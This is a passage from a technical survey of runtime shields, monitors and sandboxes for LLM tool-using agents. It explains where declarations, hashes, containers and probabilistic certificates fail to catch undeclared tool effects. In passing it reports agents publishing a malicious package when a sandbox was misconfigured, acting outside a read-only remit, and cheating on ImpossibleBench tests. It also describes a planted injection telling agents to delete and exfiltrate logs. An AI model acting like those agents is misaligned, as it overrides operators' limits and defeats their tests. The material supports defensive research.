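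A contract can also state its assumptions about the environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates what the agent must do from what it may expect of its surroundings, such as a policy service that supplies valid authorizations. The monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a violation by the agent, and it blocks in both cases. This is safer than the original shielding method, which leaves the shield with no obligations once the real environment stops matching the abstraction. But the monitor can detect a failed assumption only from what passes between the agent and its tools, so it would still miss lookup's outgoing query.

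### Pinning a contract with a hash

A contract can also go out of date while the shield is in use. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) ties each contract to a version number and to an operator-approved file that describes the tool's interface. The contract stores a SHA-256 hash of that file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. When the gate starts, it computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. Any change to the file would in practice produce a different hash, so a match shows that the file is still the one the operator approved.

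A matching hash doesn't show that the file was ever accurate. If the approved file wrongly says that lookup works entirely on the local machine, the hash will still match at every start. Correcting the file changes the hash, so the gate then blocks the tool until the operator updates the contract.

The hash also doesn't reveal changes to the tool, because the gate reads its own copy of the file. A developer can release new code or publish a new description without affecting the comparison. Gupta says the gate doesn't compare the file with the running service, and treats changes in behavior behind an unchanged description as a separate problem. The gate doesn't detect changes even to its own copy until the next restart.

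One of the gate's ten checks covers side effects, and it likewise compares one statement with another. A request may declare that it will read, write or destroy something, and the gate flags the request if the declared effect exceeds the level in the contract. A request that declares nothing passes this check. In a test, the gate flagged all 35 invented faults, such as a missing permission or an outdated version number. None of the faults involved a changed file or a tool that behaved differently from its description.

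Pinning still helps an administrator who has tested a tool, because it prevents anyone from quietly replacing the description that the tests confirmed. For the tests to remain valid, the hash would also have to cover the tool's code. That is possible for a server on the administrator's own machine, but not for a remote one, whose code the host can't inspect.

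## Holding a tool to its declared effects while it runs

If the host can make a tool's declaration true, the shield does not need to find out whether it is. For example, if the host runs the server for the dictionary tool `lookup` without network access, the tool's undeclared queries can't leave the machine. The tool still answers from its store of past terms, but it fails on new ones.

Reading code and running tests can show whether a tool does more than the shield's model allows. Restricting the tool while it runs prevents it from doing more, which is why the Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer enforced controls to hints. If the tool's declaration is false, the call then fails instead of leaking data. The shield's model has to include such failures, because a tool may already have changed a file before it fails to connect.

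Restriction works only for possible effects. It can stop a tool from deleting a backup, but it can't make make_backup write a complete one.

### Permissions for local servers

A local MCP server usually runs with all the rights of the user who started it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that removes these rights and gives back only those the server needs. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of capabilities such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves specific directories and web addresses. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts without access to the user's files or the network. Approved directories appear inside the container, read-only where reading is enough, and a firewall blocks every address that the user hasn't approved.

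One of the tested servers looks like a Google Maps client, but its code assembles a different address from character codes and contacts it instead. The firewall blocked the connection, although this behavior was not described in the manifest.

Language models write the manifests from each server's code and documentation. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but only 21 developers gave a verdict, and 17 of those verdicts were positive. Another 71 developers did not respond, and four were still discussing the manifest. Even if the 21 were typical, the true share of correct manifests could be from about 60% to 92%.

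Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). High agreement was easier to reach because a typical server needs only a few of the 17 capabilities, so most entries are an obvious no. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out a capability that the researchers had included.

If a shield relied on the manifest alone, such an omission would invalidate its proof. The container prevents this by blocking the undeclared capability, and the user notices when a call fails. Declaring an unnecessary capability doesn't invalidate the proof either, as long as the shield builds its model from the same manifest.

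The container slowed servers only slightly. It delayed startup by roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds and added less than a millisecond, on average, to operations such as reading a file. Generating all the manifests, including a second set in a different vocabulary, cost $99.25.

A bigger drawback is that the permissions apply to a whole server. If lookup shares a server with a tool that needs the network, the container lets both connect. To enforce the hints of a single tool, the host would have to run that tool separately. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a system that infers file permissions for individual tools to find security flaws. It works out which files a tool needs for its legitimate job, then checks that a harmless call still succeeds under those permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a tool stages changes in a git repository and then displays them. The tool needs write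 access because staging updates git's own records, even though a user might think of the task as reading.

A server can also misuse the access it has. In one test by Bühler and colleagues, the container did not stop an attack that exploited a flaw in how a server handled database commands, because the server needed the database. The container would likewise let query_user_profile, a tool meant to look up a user, delete the user's record. Even a server without network access can leak data if it is allowed to write to a folder that another program copies to the cloud.

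### Credentials for remote services

A container on the user's computer can't confine a remote server, which runs on somebody else's machine, but the host can still limit the credentials that the server receives. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes a proposed extension called ETDI that gives each tool its own access token with narrow rights, such as read-only access. The review also recommends short-lived credentials to limit the damage if one is stolen.

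Suppose a remote scheduling tool works with a calendar that a different company hosts. If the tool's token permits only reading, the calendar company will refuse a request to delete an event, even if the tool's description is false. The restriction holds because an independent party enforces it. If the same company runs both the tool and the calendar, the shield depends on that company to restrict itself.

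A token also can't control what happens to information after the server receives it. A remote version of lookup could forward every search term to an advertiser without any rights to the user's accounts.

### ETAS: effects that a compiler tracks

A compiler can detect some undeclared effects before a tool runs. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agents in which each tool's declaration lists the outside operations it may request. Its example tool read_source may request only Repo.read, which reads from a code repository. If a developer added a write request to the tool's code without declaring it, the compiler would reject the program. With MCP, by contrast, a developer can add a deletion to a tool's code and leave its hint unchanged.

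ETAS can also enforce the order of requests. In one example, an agent proposes a change to a program, and the workflow must ask a person for approval before applying it. Let g be the request for approval and w the request to write the change. The compiler works out that the workflow can request either g alone or g followed by w, depending on the person's answer. It then tests the condition

Pref(L(A)) ⊆ L(P)

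where L(A) contains the sequences that the program may request, Pref adds every beginning of such a sequence, and L(P) contains the sequences that the rule permits. This workflow passes because w never comes before g. If only some of a program's possible sequences comply, the compiler adds a monitor that checks each request at run time.

The rule covers only the requests, so the program must separately test whether the person said yes. One request for approval also satisfies the rule for any number of later writes. The host, Tan and colleagues' term for the software that carries out the writes, must therefore check that the person approved each write.

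The theorems in the paper establish several properties of a program that compiles:

- Every operation that the host completes is on the program's declared list.
- The program requests operations only in sequences that the compiler predicted.
- No run contains a sequence of requests that the rule forbids.
- A simulated operation still counts as a request, so an unapproved write violates the rule even in a dry run.

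These theorems concern the names of operations, such as Repo.read, and the proofs assume that the names are accurate. Tan and colleagues require that every outside action go through the checked operations and that the host's operations have no unreported effects. If the host's code for Repo.read also uploaded the file, the record would contain only Repo.read, and the compiler could not detect the upload. Tan and colleagues also assume that each permitted operation either returns a result of the declared type or fails. A false success message would satisfy that assumption.

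For a similar kind of monitor, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states the missing condition that an action must have no effects beyond those the monitor has verified. The paper makes the monitor and its enforcement responsible for meeting this condition, and notes that a new version of a tool can violate it.

The requirement that every outside action go through a check can also fail. Tan and colleagues mention a security evaluation in which the instructions to Claude Mythos 5 described an offline simulation. But a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI that affected outside users.

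ETAS still leaves an administrator with fewer things to trust. If developers wrote a hundred tools in ETAS using the same ten host operations, the administrator could examine those ten operations instead of all hundred tools. Most of this advantage disappears for existing MCP servers written in other languages, because an ETAS program would presumably have to treat each of their tools as a host operation, and the tool's declaration would still be unproved.

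The published safety tests are small. The compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four with deliberate errors. Part of a coding agent also behaved as expected in ten scenarios, but with prepared answers in place of the model and the tools. These tests support the compiler's checks but provide no evidence about the host operations.

### EPISTEME: comparing a call with its declared type

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) checks declarations against observed effects after each call. The model, rather than the tool's author, writes the declaration. Before a coding agent can run a shell command, it must give a reason and choose one of seven types. Three types, such as "collect-info", mean the command changes nothing, while the other four, such as "change-state" and "cleanup", allow changes.

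EPISTEME compares the files in the agent's workspace before and after each command. If a command declared read-only has changed a file, the system records a contradiction in a journal that the agent can't edit. A sandbox confines commands to the workspace and cuts off the network, so that lasting effects occur only where the comparison can find them. Tan and colleagues describe another incident, in which a sub-agent of OpenAI's Codex that was supposed to review code without changing it generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. Comparing the repository's files would not have revealed this.

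Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Two models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. The journal revealed the cheating in 44 of these (90%), each time through the model's stated reason. In one run, for example, the model described replacing a formula with a table of expected values "to pass the unit tests". The comparison of effects found a contradiction with the declared type in only three runs, all of them among the 44.

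The comparison could not have found much more. In 33 of the 49 runs, the model used file-editing tools to tailor its program to the faulty test. EPISTEME assigns a type to those tools itself, so the model made no claim that the effects could contradict. Requiring the model to declare a type wouldn't have helped much either, because it could truthfully have declared that it was changing the program.

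The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well such a comparison would catch false declarations by tool developers. But a host could use the same method to test developers' declarations, by checking whether a call to a tool marked read-only has changed any files or database records. This check would expose query_user_profile at its first call, but only after the tool had deleted a record.

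### ModelPlex: a proof that holds while the model fits

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain what a safety proof gains from such checks. They study computers that control physical machines, for which no model is ever exactly right. Let T be the set of steps that the model allows, and suppose a proof shows that the model, started in a permitted state, can never reach an unsafe one. If the real system also starts in a permitted state, then

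(s₀, s₁) ∈ T, (s₁, s₂) ∈ T, …, (sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∈ T implies that sₙ is safe.

The model now has to cover only the steps the system has taken so far, not every step it could take. A monitor can check those steps by comparing each pair of consecutive measurements with T. For a shield, a false declaration therefore does no harm in runs where the undeclared effect doesn't occur.

In the running example, a water tank holds 100 liters and now contains 95, and the controller adjusts the flow at least every 10 seconds. The highest safe inflow is (100 − 95)/10 = 0.5 liters per second. After four seconds at this rate, the level should be 97 liters. If the sensor reads 98, the tank hasn't overflowed, but the model is wrong and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. The system then switches to a fallback, such as closing the valve, whereas a monitor that checked only for an overflow would react only after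 one had happened.

The monitor can also check frame conditions, but only for quantities its designer has set it to measure, such as lookup's network traffic.

A step that departs from the model can itself cause a disaster. ModelPlex therefore has another monitor that checks, before each action, whether the system would stay safe if reality differed from the model by a stated amount. If the water level could be off by one liter, the controller would have to limit the inflow to 0.4 liters per second. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the deviation can be arbitrarily large.

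In a tank, pipes and pumps limit how much the level can change in a few seconds. Tools have no such limit, because a single undeclared query can take a system from complete safety to the forbidden outcome. A sandbox can impose one. If a container blocks all network traffic, the lookup tool can't leak a secret over the network, even if its declaration is wrong. The shield can then let the call run and check its remaining effects afterwards.

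### Effects discovered too late

A check after the call is often early enough, because an agent that can always stop is safe in any state that isn't forbidden. If the monitor finds an undeclared effect that has not yet broken the rule, the shield can correct its record and choose the next call based on the true state. For example, a program can open the archive from make_backup and test it before the shield permits the deletion. If a tool has read a secret file without declaring that it does so, the shield can change its recorded state from *clean* to *tainted* before the agent sends an email. The check comes too late when the undeclared effect is itself the forbidden outcome, as when lookup sends out a secret.

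A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), proves that a fallback can restore safety after a wrong control decision if the decision has had no permanent physical effect. For example, a wrong motor command is harmless if the system discards it before it reaches the motor.

Software can sometimes create such a delay on purpose. *Cordon* (2026) uses the term "commit" for the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible outside and can no longer be reversed automatically. EffectMatch, a system presented in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checks a tool's effects just before that moment. It runs a database command in a private transaction, which keeps the changes provisional, and compares them with a list of changes that the application approved in advance.

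In the paper's example, the application approves changing the status of an invoice from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, which is code that runs automatically after certain changes, then adds a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, but EffectMatch finds the extra entry and reverses both changes. It also rejects a result that lacks an approved change, so it can catch false guarantees as well as undeclared effects. In an experiment with 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected the faulty result in all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberate fault and accepted every correct run.

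The same method would undo the deletion by query_user_profile, but it can't take back an email or a search query that has already left the machine. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* adds that other systems may react to an outside effect before the agent finishes its task. Reversing the effect wouldn't necessarily reverse those reactions.

### Effects that nobody observes

Sometimes the host can't tell whether an effect occurred, such as when a payment service receives a request but its reply gets lost. EffectMatch then classifies the outcome as indeterminate and stops the dependent steps. This prevents a second payment but doesn't establish whether the first went through.

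A lost reply shows that something is wrong, but a remote dictionary service that sells its users' queries can return the same definitions, at the same speed, as one that deletes them. The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer infers quantities that sensors can't measure from related quantities that they can. This works for a slipping wheel, which changes how the car moves, but selling a query changes nothing that the host can measure. A monitor would confirm at every step that the service follows the model, even if the model is wrong that the service keeps queries private.

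EffectMatch does not start an operation if it finds a route to lasting changes that it can neither observe nor block. A shield with the same policy would refuse to use a remote tool if the service could secretly use the data and credentials it receives to do something the rule forbids.

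## What remains of a guarantee when the model omits an effect

A yes-or-no guarantee either holds or fails, but a guarantee stated as a probability could in principle weaken gradually, because a small error in the model might raise the risk only slightly. Baheri and Wei present a probabilistic certificate for tool-using agents. It specifies what the shield must know about each tool and, for one kind of error, how much the error weakens the guarantee.

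### From logs to a bound

The certificate is an upper bound on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task of at most T tool calls. To compute it, an engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files. Each combination of answers is a state. Each action is a type of tool call, which can specify the kind of argument, such as a deletion inside a protected directory. States in which harm has happened are permanent, and the agent can always choose HALT, which ends the task safely.

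For each pair of state and action, the engineer also lists the states that the call could lead to. Logs of past runs then supply the probabilities. If 3,600 of 4,000 logged calls left the state unchanged, the estimated probability of that outcome is 90%.

The engineer has to fix n, the number of records per pair, before looking at the logs, and may use only the first n. How often an agent makes a call depends on how earlier calls turned out, so a sample size chosen afterwards could bias the result. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar mistake, collecting data until the result looks precise enough, invalidates the correctness proofs of several earlier methods.

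The true probabilities will differ somewhat from the estimates. The calculation therefore allows for all probabilities within a certain distance of them, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes. The largest distance allowed is the radius:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of pairs with more than one outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates from the logs are off by more than the radius for at least one pair. With 4,000 records, 3 outcomes, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.068. Raising one probability means lowering others by the same total, so an outcome's true probability can exceed its estimate by at most half the radius, or 3.4 percentage points. If a pair has fewer than n records, the calculation allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes, including a probability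 of 1 for the worst one.

The bound follows by working backwards from the end of the task. V₀(s) is 1 if harm has happened in state s and 0 otherwise. With t calls left,

Vₜ(s) = the maximum, over permitted actions and allowed probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) · Vₜ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the listed outcomes s′. Taking the maximum over actions covers the most harmful agent that the shield would admit, and taking it over q covers the most harmful probabilities that the logs leave open.

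Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, any agent that makes only permitted calls has a risk of causing harm no greater than this bound. To build the shield, a program removes permissions one at a time until the bound falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The bound doesn't depend on the agent's language model, so an administrator can replace the model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

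The theorem was checked on a small grid whose true probabilities were known. A new shield was built from each of 100 separate sets of 12,000 logged runs. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the bound. On average, the risk was 0.8% and the bound was 7.4%.

### A hazard that never appears in the logs

A second experiment uses a simulated file system with the tools read, write, delete, send and chmod, which changes permissions. The agent has to get confirmation and then change a file in a production directory. It can cause harm by giving itself access to production before the confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs cover 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never does either.

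Baheri and Wei built five shields from the same logs and tested each with an agent that tries to cause harm:

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with the adversarial agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Forbids pairs with fewer than 10 records | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
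| Robust shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield that treats the estimates as correct assigns probability zero to any effect missing from the logs. It therefore certifies zero risk and forbids nothing, so the adversarial agent causes harm every time.

The robust shield still works because it treats a call without enough records as capable of any outcome on its list. If one of those outcomes leads to harm, the worst case gives it probability 1, and the shield forbids the call. It forbids about 4 of the 96 pairs for this reason. The crude count threshold forbids about 77, because it rejects unfamiliar calls even when all their possible outcomes are harmless. The robust shield can permit most of those calls because it has lists of what they can do.

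Its certified risk of zero also seems to come from the lists more than from the data. With 4,000 records per pair, each permitted call with a harmful outcome on its list could add about three percentage points to the bound every time the agent made it. The bound rounds to 0.00, so the lists apparently contain no harmful outcomes for the permitted calls.

The same shield then governed the scripted agent and several language models in 1,050 runs. In about a quarter of the runs, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. With the shield, no agent caused harm in any run. A smaller version completed 38.7% of tasks with the shield and 3.3% without it, because a blocked call made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped.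 These runs support the claim that one certificate can serve many agents, but they don't test the lists, because the tools were the same throughout.

### Errors in the probabilities

The radius covers errors in the estimated probabilities, and more data makes it smaller. For one of the grid shields, the bound fell from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.9%.

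*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared shields with and without such a margin in simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. With little or moderate data, shields that relied on the estimates alone often missed the required level of safety, while shields with a margin met it. With too little data, though, the margin could be so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement.

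### Dependence on history

The model also assumes that the current state and the type of call determine the probabilities, regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose that the probabilities do vary with the agent's history, by at most η, measured in the same way as the radius. Each call can then shift at most η/2 more probability toward harm. Baheri and Wei prove that enlarging the radius by η restores the guarantee and raises the bound by at most

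T · η / 2

This loss is small only if η is very small. For a task of 10 calls, η = 0.01 can weaken the guarantee by five percentage points, which was the entire risk budget in the file-system experiment.

The lookup tool that stores past answers and sends out only new terms shows how large η can get. Suppose the shield's facts don't record which terms are stored, and the actions don't distinguish stored terms from new ones. The probability of a leak is then 0 after some histories and 1 after others, so η takes its largest possible value, 2. This adds T to the bound, and a bound above 1 is true but useless. The engineer could fix this by treating lookups of stored and new terms as different actions.

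An agent's choice of arguments raises the same problem. The theorem requires a call of a given type to behave the same way whichever agent makes it. If the logged agent looked up only stored terms and a manipulated agent looks up new ones, the logs no longer describe the manipulated agent's calls.

Baheri and Wei test for dependence on history by checking whether a call's outcome varies with the previous state. They found no significant dependence in either environment. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, the test flagged four of the seven pairs it could examine. But the test can't show that η is small. On the grid, the largest measured difference was 0.14, which chance could explain. If the true difference were that large, it would add more than 1 to the bound for a 16-call task.

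### An outcome missing from the list

Neither the main theorem nor the formula for history dependence applies if a list omits a possible outcome. All the probabilities that the calculation considers give an unlisted outcome exactly zero. Suppose the rule is again that nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read a secret file. The logs contain 4,000 calls to lookup in the state *tainted*, where the agent has read a secret, and no data went out because all the terms were stored. With the earlier values for R and δ, the formula gives these results for different lists:

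| Listed outcomes | Radius | Highest leak probability considered |
|---|---|---|
| tainted | 0 | 0% |
| tainted, leaked | 0.064 | 3.2% |
| tainted, leaked, stopped | 0.068 | 3.4% |

The list with only *tainted* corresponds to the developer's false declaration that lookup has no effects. With only one outcome listed, there is nothing to estimate, so the radius is zero and the result for this call does not depend on the logs, however many are collected.

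Adding an extra outcome to the list never invalidates the theorem, but it can make a tool unusable. Adding *stopped* hardly matters, but adding *leaked* raises the bound for ten lookups to about 28%, so a shield with a 5% budget would have to restrict the tool until it had far more data.

If the model omits an outcome, the error in the certified risk depends on how often that outcome occurs. If its probability is at most p for every permitted call, the chance that it occurs within T calls is at most T · p, and the true risk exceeds the certified risk by at most roughly that amount. For p = 0.1% and ten calls, this is at most about one percentage point. But the certificate does not include a value for p. If the agent looks up a new term, p is 1, and the true risk can be 100% when the certified risk is zero.

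For tasks of unlimited length, even a tiny p can change the result completely. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually succeeding is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite number of tails can show that heads is impossible. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves a related result for a broad class of games. Small changes in the probabilities have only small effects on a game's value if the set of possible outcomes stays the same, but the value can jump if that set changes.

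Researchers who don't have a list of possible outcomes often assume that every outcome has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, no other outcome is possible once those seen so far leave less than the minimum probability unaccounted for. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields this way that met their safety requirement, although they needed a minimum amount of data to construct one. With a minimum probability of 1% and an accepted error of 5%, their method would need about 370 identical results for a single call.

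The assumption is hard to defend for tools. An effect that occurs in one call in 10,000 violates it, and a weekly upload could too. Engineers can't detect the violation from the records, because the assumption is what allows them to stop looking for further outcomes.

### Where the list comes from

Baheri and Wei call knowledge of the possible outcomes a mild assumption, and it was in their experiments, because they had created both environments. They don't explain how they drew up the lists of outcomes for the file system. For somebody else's tool, an engineer would have to rely on the sources from earlier sections, such as hints, descriptions, code and tests. If the engineer believes a false readOnlyHint, for example, the list will omit the tool's changes. Estimating probabilities from logs therefore doesn't remove the need to find out what a tool can do.

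Other probabilistic safeguards for agents rely on similar knowledge. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a model from recorded runs and uses it to predict when an agent is heading for harm. It gives a small probability to transitions that are missing from the records, but only if an expert's rules allow them. This default is safer than that of Baheri and Wei's lists because a transition counts as possible unless a rule excludes it. If the expert forgets a rule, an unnecessary outcome stays in the model, whereas an engineer who forgets an entry in the lists removes a real one. However, the small probability is an estimate, not a worst case.

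*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds a tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers. This suits tools for which the tester knows what a failure looks like, such as one that removes personal data from text. The method assumes that attackers can't influence when the tool fails, so it would not cover a tool that leaks only when given a particular input.

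An engineer can avoid separate lists by listing every state as a possible outcome of every call. This is always sound, but it roughly doubled the radius on the grid. A larger problem is that every call then has a harmful outcome on its list. For a ten-call task with 16 states, 96 pairs and a budget of 5%, the radius would have to fall to about 0.01. If the logs showed no harm, this would take about 360,000 records of each call in each state. A shield with fewer records would have to forbid nearly everything.

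No list, however long, can help if the shield's state doesn't record the effect. Baheri and Wei compute the state from the transcript of calls and replies, as MENTOR does. If lookup's outgoing query leaves no trace there, lookup appears in the logs to change nothing, and the theorem can hold for the recorded state while the secret leaves the machine. Kueffner and colleagues point out that their method and the others they survey require an observer who always sees exactly which state the system is in. Someone therefore has to know that lookup might send data out before they can decide to record its network traffic.

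### The same omission in a logical shield

A purely logical shield needs the same lists but no probabilities, because it permits a call only if every listed outcome is acceptable. Alshiekh and colleagues note that this works even if the real probabilities are only approximately known. The shield needs no logs, and an unlucky sample can't invalidate its proof. But it is stricter than the probabilistic shield. On the grid, where moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction, it would forbid every move that could slip into the hazard, while the probabilistic shield permits some of them within its budget. In the file system, where the certified risk is zero, the two would probably permit much the same calls.

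Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write logical guarantees of this kind as an implication:

assumptions about the environment → guarantees of the system

As in the original shielding method, a false assumption leaves the system with no obligations. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. For a shield, one assumption might be that lookup never sends data out. If lookup does send data out, even in one call in a million, the proof puts no bound on the probability of a leak.

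Someone who knew the probability p of the omitted effect could still bound the risk by T · p, as with the probabilistic certificate. But p would have to come from outside the proof and hold even for calls that an attacker induces.

Another approach is to count errors instead of estimating their probability. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, calculate how many disturbances, or steps with an unintended outcome, a controller can withstand from each state. This could help a shield with some rules. Suppose the shield permits deleting a database only after two different tools have each reported making a backup. If one tool wrote an empty archive, the other backup still exists, so the shield can tolerate one false report.

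A leak leaves no such margin for error, because a single undeclared query breaks the rule. Neider and colleagues also require possible disturbances to be modeled as extra transitions. An engineer who believes that lookup runs entirely on the local machine has no reason to add one for its outgoing query. If the engineer added every conceivable disturbance as a precaution, the model would include a direct step from every state to the forbidden outcome, and the calculation would then show that the shield can't withstand even one disturbance.
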